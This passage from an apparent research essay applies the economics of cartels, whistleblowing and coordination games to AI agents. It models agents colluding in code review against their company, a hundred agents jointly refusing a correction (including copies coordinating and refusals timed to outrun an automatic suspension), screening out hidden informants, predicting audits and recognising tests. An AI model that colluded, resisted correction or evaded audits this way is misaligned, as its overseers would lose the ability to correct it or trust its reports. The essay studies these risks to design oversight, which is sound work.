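The overseer could also protect informants from retaliation. Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's proposed rule for pricing algorithms, which guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others then punish it. In the review case, the company could give A 2 points a day for as long as B retaliates. A would then earn 3 points a day until B reacted and at least 2 afterwards, so it would gain by defecting however long B took to react. If both agents foresee this, neither colludes and the company never has to give out the points.

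However, a pair that shares its income could fake the quarrel to collect the guarantee. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to harvest rewards, or make false accusations. Motta and Polo avoid the problem of false accusations by assuming that the authority never convicts an innocent firm. A reward of 20 points could tempt an honest agent to invent a conspiracy, so the company would need evidence that the informant could not have forged, such as the company's own logs. Agents that drifted into collusion during training may also have nothing to confess, because they may not internally represent their behaviour as collusion.

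### Retaliation against informants

Other agents might also retaliate outside the review game, by corrupting an informant's files or refusing to help it with later tasks. If the expected harm from this is H points, the reward must exceed 2/(r + m) + H.

Promising anonymity does not protect an informant if the overseer's response reveals who reported. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, models a wrongdoer who can threaten an informant with retaliation if the authority intervenes. An authority that responds too readily to reports shows the wrongdoer when someone has reported. This makes the threat easier to target, so potential informants stay silent.

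The company can blur this signal by auditing at random. Suppose that it audits the pair every week that A informs and never otherwise. If B threatens to do H points of damage to A after any audit, A loses the full H by informing. If the company instead audits in 60 per cent of weeks with a report and 20 per cent of weeks without one, informing raises the chance of retaliation by only 40 percentage points, so A's expected loss from informing falls to 0.4H. B also has to carry out its threat in a fifth of the weeks in which A stayed loyal, much as Green and Porter's firms had to start price wars after bad luck, even when no firm had cheated. But the company then ignores 40 per cent of the reports it receives.

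Random audits are especially important for protecting informants in small groups. If A reports an arrangement that only A and B know about, B can work out who informed unless an audit could have uncovered it. An informant is harder to identify when ten agents share the secret, though they might still find out by comparing logs or simulating one another.

Code transparency poses a deeper threat to anonymity. Suppose B can read A's whole program and finds a line that makes A inform the company if another agent proposes collusion. Even if A's report would be anonymous, B can see in advance that A would inform, so it never makes the proposal. A then has no collusion to report and cannot earn the reward, however large. A one-off reward breaks up collusion between fast agents, but agents that fully understand each other's code can screen out informants before the collusion begins.

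This screening works only if B can see everything that determines whether A informs. The company could put the instruction to inform in a private part of A's prompt, or have a separate program read A's log and make the report. A would then have what Duclaux and colleagues call an undetectable deviation, which this time helps the overseer. With the numbers used earlier, making a quarter of the agents hidden informants would be enough to deter the rest if each exposed agent lost 6 points. The company would need to hide them well, since another copy of the model might recognise an informant from its behaviour.

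Requiring several reports before acting would protect agents from false accusations, but it can discourage true ones. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, study an offender with several potential victims, each of whom is more willing to report if others do too. When the punishment is very large compared with the gain from an offence, an offender who has harmed one victim is less willing to harm a second. A victim therefore has reason to think that the others have not been harmed and will not report. In equilibrium, reports can carry almost no information and offences are common. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, find a similar problem when witnesses risk retaliation and a court combines accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence. One remedy in the 2019 paper is a smaller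 punishment. A company that deleted any agent accused by three others might hear less from its agents than one that imposed a modest penalty.

### Joint resistance as a threshold game

Potential informants who wait for one another face the same kind of problem as agents considering joint resistance. Suppose a hundred agents run a company's software and all want to avoid a correction. If at least a share k of them refuse it, the company must give way and each agent that refused gains 2 points. If fewer refuse, the company goes ahead with the correction and each agent that refused loses 1 point. An agent that complies gets 0 in either case.

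If everyone knows k, there are two equilibria. Every agent refuses if it expects the rest to do so, and every agent complies if it expects to be alone. Suppose instead that an agent has no idea how many others will refuse and considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. It then expects success with probability 1 − k, and refusing gives it on average

2(1 − k) − k = 2 − 3k,

which is positive if k is below two thirds.

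This belief follows from a small amount of private uncertainty, though it may seem arbitrary. Morris and Shin's *Global Games* surveys games in which each player receives a slightly noisy signal of the underlying conditions. Suppose each agent has its own estimate of k, with a tiny error. Agents with very low estimates refuse regardless of what the others do, because they think one refusal would be enough. Agents with very high estimates comply regardless, because they think even a unanimous refusal would fail. Agents with slightly less extreme estimates take this into account, and the same reasoning extends inwards from both ends until it reaches a single cutoff, below which agents refuse and above which they comply.

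An agent at the cutoff expects those with lower estimates to refuse and those with higher estimates to comply. Since it does not know where its own estimate ranks among the hundred, it considers every turnout about equally likely. It must also be indifferent between refusing and complying, so the cutoff is at two thirds. When the errors are very small, nearly all the agents refuse if k is below two thirds and nearly all comply if it is above.

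In general, the cutoff is the gain from success divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from failure. If an agent loses 4 points from failure instead of 1, the cutoff falls to one third. The company can also raise k by keeping enough spare capacity to run without most of the agents. Giving 0.5 points to every agent that reports the plan instead of joining would lower the cutoff to one half.

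#### Shared information and copies

The argument for a single outcome depends on agents having separate evidence. If they all see a precise public signal, such as a post announcing that the company has no backup, each knows what the others have seen. They can then all refuse or all comply, and the theory no longer determines which. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, by Morris, Shin and Yildiz, discusses the objection that coordination often generates public information, for example through market prices. A message board where agents discuss a correction could also generate public information.

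Copies of one model may not have separate evidence. Suppose half the agents are copies that will certainly make the same choice as a given agent, and every level of turnout among the rest is equally likely. If the agent counts its own refusal as evidence that its copies will refuse, it expects at least half the group to refuse. For k above one half, the probability of success is 2 − 2k, and refusing is worthwhile if k is below five sixths. The company would then need more spare capacity than for agents that judge independently.

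Agents may still resist when their information is poor. According to *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023), when players know their information is poor, more of them choose the best response to a uniform belief about the others' actions. In this example, that means refusing if agents expect k to be below two thirds. When players are unsure of the information's quality, more of them instead choose an action whose payoff is constant, which here is compliance. An overseer might therefore do better to leave agents unsure how far they can trust their information than to give them information they know to be noisy. This would help only if AI agents dislike ambiguity as the players in the model do.

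#### Visible and reversible refusals

Agents can avoid much of the risk if they can watch one another. Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2023) point out that people in real coordination problems, such as depositors in a bank run, can often wait to see what others do. Suppose eight of ten agents must refuse for the refusal to succeed. They decide one after another, and everyone sees each refusal, which is final. If seven have refused, the next agent is certain to gain 2 points by refusing. The agent before it can foresee this, and so can each earlier agent, so the first can safely refuse. This works at any threshold, including those above two thirds.

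It fails if the overseer can intervene partway through. If each agent takes a second to respond, eight refusals take eight seconds, so a person watching the log would probably be too late. But an automatic rule that suspended the system after the third refusal would leave the agents that had already refused exposed to the loss from a failed attempt. Seeing each other's refusals helps the agents most when the overseer cannot see them, or sees them only after the threshold has been passed.

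Being able to withdraw quickly also reduces the risk of joining. If an agent loses 1 point for each day it holds out in a failed refusal, one that gives up after 15 minutes loses only about 0.01 points. The cutoff rises from two thirds to more than 99 per cent, so an agent would be willing to try unless nearly everyone had to take part. But a refusal that an agent can withdraw at any moment is weak evidence that it will hold out, so it does less to persuade others. Kovac and Steiner (2013) find in *Reversibility in dynamic coordination problems* that the option to reverse a move can help or hamper efficient coordination, depending on simple features of the problem.

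An overseer could make quick withdrawal less useful by imposing a fixed penalty for any refusal, however brief, because the agent could not reduce the penalty by reacting faster. But the penalty might also stop an agent from briefly refusing an instruction it had good reason to question.

### When overseers and agents can read each other

An overseer that can read the agents' code can refuse, before any collusion occurs, to deploy a program that would pass a faulty module. But a program may review honestly with one partner and collude with another. DUPOC passes a module only if it can prove that the other program will pass DUPOC's module in return, so a company that tested it alongside an honest reviewer would see it report every fault. To detect the potential for collusion, the company would have to examine DUPOC's code or test it with a copy of itself. With a large library of agents, it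 might have to check every pairing. Even these tests would fail if the program could recognise them.

The agents may also be able to read the overseer's rule. If it audits every module longer than 500 lines, they can pass each other's faults in shorter ones. Random audits reveal less if the agents cannot predict them. Suppose the company audits the pair on 20 per cent of days and, when it finds collusion, deducts 10 points from each agent but does not remove them. If the agents cannot tell which days it will choose, colluding every day earns each of them an average of 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 0 points a day, and any larger penalty makes honesty better. If they can predict the audits, they can behave honestly on those days and collude on the rest, earning 1.6 points a day. The company can therefore publish the 20 per cent figure safely, as long as it does not reveal the random numbers before the audit.

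Publishing the rest of the rule may even help. Once the company has A's evidence, it could save points by withholding the promised reward, and if A expects this, it has no reason to inform. A could rely on the promise if it could read the program that issues the reward and confirm that the company runs that version. A could also check in the program that the company never discloses who made a report. An overseer would then want agents to be able to read its promises easily, while hiding its audit draws and the identities of its informants from them.

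## Laboratory experiments with people

Economists have tested several of these predictions by paying students to play the games against each other. Experiments can show which equilibrium people reach, which the theory often leaves open. Researchers can also change one feature, such as the reaction lag, and keep everything else the same.

### Prisoner's Dilemmas lasting sixty seconds

Friedman and Oprea had pairs of students in California play Prisoner's Dilemmas that lasted exactly one minute. Each player could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw the other's switches almost instantly. Points built up continuously, and after each game the players moved to new partners chosen at random. Over a full minute, mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, and mutual defection earned each player 4 or 8. If only one player cooperated, the cooperator earned nothing and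 the defector earned 14 or 18. The experiment used all four combinations of these payoffs.

For comparison, other groups played the same games but could not react as quickly. In one version, the minute had eight subperiods, and players learned their partner's choice only at the end of each. In another, players made a single choice for the whole minute. The table shows the median share of time that both players cooperated in games after the first twelve.

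| Temptation | Mutual defection | Free switching | Eight subperiods | Single choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All four sets | | 89.3% | 25.0% | 0% |

On this scale, the review case has a temptation payoff of 13.3 and a mutual-defection payoff of 3.3, so it is slightly more favourable to cooperation than the first row.

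The payoffs mattered much less when players could react quickly. Raising the payoff for mutual defection from 4 to 8 eliminated cooperation in the median game with eight subperiods, but made little difference when players could switch freely. This fits the earlier calculation that fast agents can keep colluding almost regardless of how much credit they would get for reporting a fault.

Friedman and Oprea then ran new sessions with the second payoff set, dividing the minute into anything from two to sixty subperiods. Cooperation never took hold with two or four. It rose almost in a straight line as the subperiods became shorter, and with sixty it came close to the level under free switching. The results closely matched a formula from their theory of near-equilibria, which predicts that the median share of time in mutual cooperation is

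1 − √2 × xτ / (10 − y),

where x is the temptation payoff, y is the payoff for mutual defection and τ is the reaction lag as a fraction of the whole game. For this payoff set, the formula gives 47 per cent with eight subperiods and 93 per cent with sixty.

τ measures reaction time as a fraction of the game's length. The students typically took 0.62 seconds to answer a defection, about 1 per cent of the one-minute game. Two agents that need a minute to react in a 40-hour project have a lag of 0.04 per cent, so the formula predicts almost unbroken cooperation. However, people already cooperated about 90 per cent of the time, so faster reactions could add little. The formula also assumes that players ignore small gains, which some programs might not do.

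When a player defected before the final ten seconds, the pair returned to cooperation in 85 per cent of cases. Some players "blitzed", switching to defection and back before their partner could react. This earned them a fraction of a cent, and Friedman and Oprea regard it mainly as error or relief from boredom. Agents that do not get bored might blitz less. But an agent much faster than its partner could blitz profitably throughout the game, so a difference in speed might undermine cooperation even though speed itself supports it. The students all had similar reflexes, so the experiment cannot show whether this would happen.

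### Known and random endings

These players knew exactly when each game would end, which in theory should make cooperation unravel. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2011) tested whether a random ending would help sustain cooperation. In the experiment, 192 students in Bologna played games that lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, or that ended at random after an average of 20 or 60 seconds. Players could switch about six times a second and never met the same partner twice.

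In the longer games, players cooperated 65.5 per cent of the time with a known ending and 66.9 per cent with a random one. In the shorter games, the figures were 63.3 and 52.3 per cent. A known ending therefore made little difference in the longer games and increased cooperation in the shorter ones. Dal Bó had found the opposite in an earlier experiment with slow rounds. When games averaged two rounds, people cooperated 28 per cent of the time with a random ending and 12.5 per cent with a known one.

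Most of the Bologna pairs stopped cooperating just before a known ending, but they learned to wait longer. In the 60-second games, they stopped 5.8 seconds before the end in the first eight games and 3.4 seconds before it in the last seven. In games with slow rounds, people usually stop cooperating earlier as they gain experience.

A 2006 proposal would have replaced competition authorities' random audits with long, announced audits of one industry at a time, on the theory that a cartel with a known end date would collapse early. Based on these results, Bigoni and colleagues suggest that the policy might instead raise prices in markets where firms react quickly. Similarly, if a company told A and B on Monday that it would separate them on Friday, they might give honest reviews only in the last few minutes of the week.

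### Larger groups and partial cooperation

Speed helps larger groups much less. *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) tested groups of two, three, four, six and nine in fast games with random endings. The payoffs for full cooperation, full defection and a lone deviation were the same for every group size. This kept the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation the same too, so any effect of size had to come from which equilibrium the players reached.

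Average cooperation fell steadily as groups got larger, from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more as they played more games. Groups of four or more did not, and they lost almost all their cooperation within the first minute of a game.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. Suppose each player either cooperates until somebody defects or always defects. Cooperation lasts only if everyone chooses the first plan. If each of the others does so independently with probability p, the chance that all of them do is p^(N − 1) in a group of N. With the simplest of the three payoff sets, cooperating is worthwhile when

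p ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ]^(1/(N − 1)).

The discount factor δ was about 0.9983 per tenth of a second. A player in a pair should therefore cooperate if the other has at least a 0.2 per cent chance of cooperating. In a group of nine, a player should cooperate only if each of the others has at least a 45 per cent chance of doing so.

This obstacle might disappear if the agents were copies of one model. If the eight others were certain to make the same choice, the chance that all would cooperate would be p rather than p⁸, and the required probability would again be 0.2 per cent, however large the group. The participants were strangers whose choices were not linked in this way, so the experiment cannot show that large groups of copies would find it hard to collude.

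In half of the sessions, players could choose any level of cooperation with a slider. Cooperation was far lower in these sessions. The slider might have let players build trust gradually, by starting low and raising their level as others did, but too few were willing to raise their level first. Only a few pairs, and no larger groups, came close to full cooperation. AI reviewers would often have intermediate options too, such as passing a module but recommending more tests. A and B might therefore find it harder to establish collusion than if they could only pass or report a module.

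### Noisy prices and slower decisions

In the experiments so far, players could see exactly how much the others were cooperating. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012) tested the prediction that speed can hurt colluders who see only a noisy signal in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*. They had 96 students in the Netherlands play in pairs, with each student running a firm that could produce 3 or 4 units. Both firms saw the market price but not each other's output.

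If both firms produced 3 units, each earned 2 points per period on average. If both produced 4, each earned nothing. If their choices differed, the larger producer earned 4 and the smaller one lost 1. Cheating lowered the expected price by 1, but random noise moved the price by at least that much 44 per cent of the time.

Firms had to keep the same output for one, two or three periods, depending on their group. With the experiment's parameters, collusion is an equilibrium only when firms keep their output fixed for two periods. With one period, firms get too little evidence of cheating, and with three, a firm that cheats has too much time to profit.

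Firms colluded 24.7 per cent of the time with one-period decisions, 25.4 per cent with two-period decisions and 20.5 per cent with three-period decisions. These differences were not statistically significant, so this experiment did not show the clear benefit of speed that Friedman and Oprea's did. Firms also colluded about as often when theory ruled out a collusive equilibrium as when it allowed one.

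Firms that could react every period colluded the most at first, but their collusion declined over the seven games that each student played, as did collusion among firms that waited three periods. Collusion did not decline among firms that waited two periods. By the last games, these firms colluded the most, as the theory predicts, but their lead over firms that could react every period was not statistically significant. Bigoni and colleagues had only four independent groups of players for each waiting time, and the longest wait was only three times the shortest, so they could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

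AI agents could play many more than seven games without tiring. If the trend continued, fast agents with noisy information would collude less with practice. In the Bologna experiment, however, players saw each other's actions clearly, and practice increased cooperation. So an overseer cannot predict whether experience will make agents more or less prone to collude without knowing how clearly they see each other's actions.

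### Shared and private signals

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) kept the pace of play fixed and varied what players could see. About 200 students in New York played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a 90 per cent chance of another round after each round. Some saw their partner's actions exactly, while others saw a signal that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. In one version of the noisy signal, both players saw the signals about both of them. In another, each player saw only the signal about the other, so a player could not tell whether the partner had received a false alarm.

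In the last four games, players cooperated 46 per cent of the time with exact observation, 58 per cent with shared noisy signals and 46 per cent with private ones. Noise therefore did not reduce cooperation, which was significantly more common with shared noisy signals than with exact observation.

Players managed this by changing their strategies. With exact observation, cooperative players commonly punished the first defection. With noisy signals, they commonly let a single bad signal pass. If players with shared signals had defected forever after the first bad signal about either of them, a false alarm would have ended cooperation in 19 per cent of rounds, and they would have gained only about 37 per cent as much as from full cooperation. Players with private signals also overlooked single bad signals, but once they began punishing, they were less ready to return to cooperation than players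 with shared signals.

Cooperation was easy to sustain in this game, since with exact observation it needed a discount factor of only about 0.26, and the actual one was 0.9. Aoyagi and colleagues also note that earlier experiments disagree about whether a little shared noise raises or lowers cooperation. Still, their results suggest that an overseer cannot rely on slightly noisy verdicts to stop two patient agents from cooperating, because each agent can learn to ignore an occasional bad signal.

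Changing partners may work better. Aoyagi and colleagues describe experiments by Duffy and Ochs in which people in small groups met a random member of their group each round and did not see what happened in other pairs. Cooperation broke down even where an equilibrium could support it. This supports the earlier suggestion of changing reviewers after every review, although agents could still use a shared log to learn how a new partner had treated others, or make a good guess because they run the same model.

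### Fines, leniency and rewards

None of these experiments included an overseer, and nobody told the players that cooperating was wrong. People might be less willing to collude than to cooperate. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) studied a situation closer to the overseer's by adding an authority that punished cartels.

Students in Stockholm and Rome played in pairs, each acting as a firm that chose a price from 0 to 12. Each firm earned 100 points per round if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9, the price that maximized their joint profit. A firm that charged 7 while its partner charged 9 earned 296, and the partner earned 20. Two firms formed a cartel if both agreed to discuss prices. They could do so only by exchanging proposed minimum prices, and either firm was free to break any agreement.

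Without enforcement, cartels carried no risk of a fine. In the other three versions, the authority had a 10 per cent chance each round of discovering a cartel and fining each member 200 points. Either firm could also report the cartel, before or after seeing its partner's price. With fines alone, a firm that reported still paid the full fine. With leniency, a sole reporter paid nothing. With rewards, a sole reporter paid nothing and also received its partner's fine.

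| | No enforcement | Fines only | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without a cartel that formed one in a given round | 71.6% | 31.5% | 17.8% | 22.0% |
| Pairs with a cartel in an average round | 96.1% | 58.3% | 26.4% | 23.0% |
| Firms that reported secretly when undercutting | n/a | 0.2% | 70.4% | 90.5% |

Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised average prices above the level without enforcement, because the surviving cartels charged more. Bigoni and colleagues found that firms used the fine to punish their partners. When only the partner had undercut the agreed price, 28.6 per cent of firms reported the cartel afterwards, although they lost 200 points too. An overseer's penalty could strengthen collusion between AI agents in the same way. If B could expose past collusion and have both agents fined, it could threaten A with a harsher punishment than a return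 to honest reviews.

Leniency brought average prices below those with fines alone, but not below those without any enforcement. Fewer cartels formed under leniency, but those that did were more stable. With rewards for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level. Some firms still formed cartels, mainly to report their partner and collect the reward.

The rewards worked even though they were too small to rule out collusion in theory. Charging the best joint price was still an equilibrium in all four versions. The reward that would make collusion impossible is therefore the most an overseer may need to offer, and a smaller one can be enough if it leads agents to expect betrayal. Copies of one model may expect betrayal less, because they could infer from their own reasoning that the others would stay loyal.

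Betrayal also created lasting distrust. With fines alone, almost 40 per cent of convicted cartels formed again immediately. With leniency, partners almost never formed a new cartel after one of them had undercut the other and reported the cartel. A company that erased its agents' memories after each project would also remove this distrust.

Free conversation may weaken these effects considerably. Dijkstra and Haan report an experiment in which firms could write whatever they liked, which helped them build trust and settle disputes. Fewer firms undercut or reported each other than in experiments that restricted communication. Even when the authority fined and dissolved a cartel under a leniency programme, prices did not fall. AI agents that exchange messages in ordinary language are closer to these firms than to firms that could only propose minimum prices. An overseer might therefore have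 to restrict what agents can say to each other for leniency to do much good.

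## Evidence from markets with public prices and pricing software

Sellers can collude at their buyers' expense, much as A and B can collude at the company's expense. Several governments have forced sellers to publish their prices, and many petrol stations now let software set theirs. Economists have used these changes to measure the effects of better observation and faster reactions outside the laboratory.

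### Publishing sellers' prices

Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete used to give customers secret discounts that averaged more than a quarter of the list price. In October 1993 the country's competition authority decided to publish what 18 plants actually charged for two grades of concrete, hoping that builders would shop around. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that the average published price instead rose by 19 per cent between January and October 1994. Consumer prices rose by 1.9 per cent over roughly the same period.

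The timing suggests that publication caused the rise. Around the city of Aarhus, where the sampled plants supplied nearly the whole market, the lowest prices barely moved until the first figures came out in April. By July, prices had risen by 20 to 25 per cent. Prices at individual plants had differed from the local average by up to 30 per cent, but this gap shrank to between 2 and 4 per cent as the largest discounts disappeared. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority sampled only half of the plants.

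The figures were about three months old when they appeared, but this hardly mattered, because at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, a three-month delay reduces the weight of future profits by only about 2.5 per cent. Previously, the firms could not see each other's discounts at all. Albaek and colleagues doubt that the industry's trade association could have solved this problem, because a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to misreport them. The authority collected actual invoice prices, so the firms could trust its figures. A company might similarly help its agents coordinate if it verified their verdicts and posted the results where all the agents could read them.

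Other explanations for the rise seem weak. Construction was recovering, but concrete production remained below its 1991 level, plants had ample spare capacity, and cement became cheaper. However, Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 and no comparison regions where prices went unpublished. The authority also sampled only the first month of each quarter, so the published figures would overstate the rise if plants moved some discounts to other months. The authority ended publication in 1996.

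A later Chilean policy allowed a better comparison because it took effect in stages. In 2012 the government required petrol stations to post every price change on a public website within 15 minutes, starting with the region around Santiago and adding the rest of the country over the next four months. In *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, Luco (2018) compared cities on the website with cities not yet on it. Stations' margins, the difference between the retail price and the wholesale price plus taxes, rose by about 9 per cent on average.

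Luco explains the result with a model much like the calculation for A and B. The website helps rivals notice undercutting sooner, which makes high prices easier to sustain. But it also shows drivers where petrol is cheapest, so undercutting wins a station more customers and is more tempting.

Making prices public can raise or lower margins. Luco used data from a price-search app to measure how often people looked up prices near each station. Margins rose most where people searched little and fell in some areas where they searched a lot. They rose by about 12 per cent in the poorest areas and fell by 4 per cent in the richest, where people searched more. The app data do not show whether a search came from a driver or from a station manager checking on rivals, so the evidence that margins rose on average is stronger than the evidence for why they rose.

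A similar German rule lowered prices. Since 2013, petrol stations have had to report every price change to a central database, which passes the data to apps and websites. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared German stations with French ones and found that the rule reduced petrol prices by about 2.7 per cent and diesel prices by about 1.8 per cent. These effects are large relative to sellers' margins. Montag puts the fall in petrol prices at four to six euro cents a litre, when margins are only around ten cents.

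German drivers gained information from the database, but sellers learned little because the big oil companies already made their stations check local rivals several times a day. Petrol buyers gained more than diesel buyers, who drive about twice as far and already followed prices more closely. This would explain why petrol prices fell further. Local radio reports about cheap stations reduced prices again. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026) add in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* that the policy works better where there are many sellers.

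Information aimed at buyers had similar effects elsewhere. *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices* (Ater and Rigbi, 2018) found that Israeli supermarket prices fell by 4 to 5 per cent after chains had to publish them online. Luco cites a study of Italian motorways in which signs showing nearby stations' prices cut margins by 20 per cent.

If A and B can already see each other's verdicts, they learn nothing new when the company gets access too, as in Germany. If they cannot already see them, the Chilean results suggest that a log open to everyone is most dangerous when the company rarely reads it.

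### Software that answers price cuts

When pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, gas stations could already see each other's prices, identified by station, in real time. Theory predicts that when sellers can observe each other this clearly, reacting faster will help them collude.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) tested this without knowing which stations used the software. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017. Since stations might adopt software for reasons that also affect their margins, the researchers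 used adoption by other stations of the same brand to isolate the software's effect.

Adopting the pricing software raised margins by roughly 15 per cent overall, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. When all did, margins rose by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none had. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, a station should have gained even as the only adopter in its market. This pattern is therefore good evidence that the software weakened competition.

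Stations in fully automated markets also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. The faster replies partly reflect the method, which used response speed to identify adopters. The difference between cuts and increases is harder to explain this way. However, Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the firms involved. They also cannot tell whether competing stations used the same software, which could have coordinated their prices centrally.

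*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg 2025) has better data on adoption, covering which algorithm each Swedish station used between 2021 and 2023. The few stations that used AI had somewhat lower margins on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. In markets with two stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did. With so few AI stations, most probably faced rivals that did not use AI, so the lower margins do not contradict the German finding that margins rise only when every rival adopts. The Swedish evidence supports the claim about speed better than the claim about profits.

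Evidence from online retail is less direct. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon in 2022 consistent with tacit collusion (coordination without an explicit agreement).

People may also use software to coordinate deliberately. Aprix, a Brazilian pricing firm, told petrol stations in its webinars that price cuts almost never pay and that attacking the market would provoke retaliation. Brazil's competition authority settled its case against Aprix in April 2026 without finding that collusion had occurred (Truth on the Market, *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?*, 2026). In California, a lawsuit alleges that petrol stations used a common algorithm to share confidential information and raise prices (ArentFox Schiff, *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*).

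### Slow learning and partial speed limits

Sellers who can see each other's prices can still take years to learn to coordinate. Luco cites research by Byrne and de Roos on Perth, Australia, where petrol stations had to tell the authorities their next day's prices and took twelve years to learn to use the system to coordinate effectively. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol firms that signalled to each other through prices on a digital platform and went through three years of price wars and experiments before reaching a stable arrangement. Sellers spent much of this time discovering one another's strategies, which might take copies of one AI model less time.

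A German rule introduced on 1 April 2026 partly limits how quickly petrol stations can change prices. Stations had been changing prices more than 20 times a day. They may now raise them only once a day, at noon, but can still cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant change for diesel. The study covers only four weeks, has no comparison group, and falls shortly after the Iran War disrupted fuel markets. The effect was largest at first and then faded. Studies of a similar Austrian rule found no clear effect on average prices.

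One possible explanation is that the rule made rivals' prices more predictable without slowing the price cuts that stations could use to punish one another. Another is that stations set a higher price at noon because they cannot raise it again until the next day. The first explanation suggests how a speed limit on AI agents could fail. If the company delayed A's and B's approvals but let them report faults at once, either agent could still retaliate immediately.

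### High prices without collusion

Higher prices alone do not prove collusion. Costs or demand may have risen, or software may have become better at charging each customer what they will pay. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that differences in pricing speed can also raise prices, even when every seller pursues only its own profit. In the paper's hourly data from five large online retailers, some retailers changed prices much more often than others, and the faster ones seemed to use automatic rules that responded to rivals' prices.

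A simple example shows the effect. Suppose two retailers have no costs, and each sells 28 units, minus 3 for every dollar of its own price, plus 2 for every dollar of its rival's. If they choose prices at the same time, each charges $7 in equilibrium and earns $147. Now suppose one can change its price only once a week, while the other can respond within the hour. The slow retailer knows that its rival will respond to a low price by charging less too, so it gains less from a low price than it would if they chose at the same time. It does best by charging $8, and the fast retailer's best response is about $7.33. The slow retailer then earns about $149 and the fast one about $161. Neither has threatened the other or given up any profit to keep prices high. If they colluded fully, each would charge $14 and earn $196.

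Commitment can raise prices further. In the model in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), one firm adopts a fast algorithm and commits to it for several periods. It can then raise prices substantially even if its rival cares only about short-run profit and cannot collude. Something similar could happen in the review case. Suppose B must give its verdict first, and A has visibly committed to passing B's module only if B passes A's. B then scores 2 by passing and 0 by reporting, so it passes even if only A planned the arrangement and the two will never meet again.

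Prices can rise when one seller sees less of its rivals' pricing. After an antitrust settlement in Australia, one petrol chain lost access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices, while the others kept their access. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) found that price competition then weakened. The chain could no longer respond to each change, which in effect committed it to its own prices, much like the slow retailer in the example. Il Sole 24 Ore's *High petrol prices aren't just down to the war* identifies the chain as Coles and reports an estimated gain to the oil companies of A$33 million a year. Hiding A's verdicts from B while A can still see B's might backfire in a similar way.

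A seller's responses to its rivals' prices give better evidence of collusion than its own prices do, but they can still be ambiguous, since an honest competitor may also match a price cut. The company would have the same difficulty if A and B approved many faulty modules. They might be colluding, or they might run on the same model and overlook the same faults. The company would learn more by checking whether B becomes stricter with A's modules after A reports one of B's.

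### How far the comparison goes

Buyers can punish sellers only by going elsewhere, and competition authorities often cannot punish tacit collusion. Clark and Ershov note that in most jurisdictions a firm can independently adopt pricing software without breaking competition law, even if prices rise as a result. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, collects real-time fuel price reports partly to help it act against abuses of market power (*Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*). Margins still rose when stations automated their pricing under this system.

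A company can separate, retrain or remove its agents without first proving an agreement. Sellers who collude tacitly face almost no risk of comparable action, so these markets show how observation and speed affect collusion when the overseer sees a great deal but has little power to intervene. They do not show how well collusion survives frequent removals or large rewards for informing.

An overseer may also be able to test its agents before deploying them. Clark and Ershov discuss proposals for authorities to run pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Such testing is easier for a short pricing rule than for a language model, which may recognise the test.

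Sellers also have a reason to collude, because they profit when buyers pay more. Market data can therefore show how observation and speed affect agents that already want to work against a third party, but not whether AI agents would want to do so.

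## Experiments on whether AI agents coordinate when given the means

Market data doesn't let researchers control how observation and speed are combined. Those who build their own agents can vary one and hold the other fixed, but few have. Most experiments on AI agents vary something else, such as the agents' instructions, and include observation or code transparency in every condition.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

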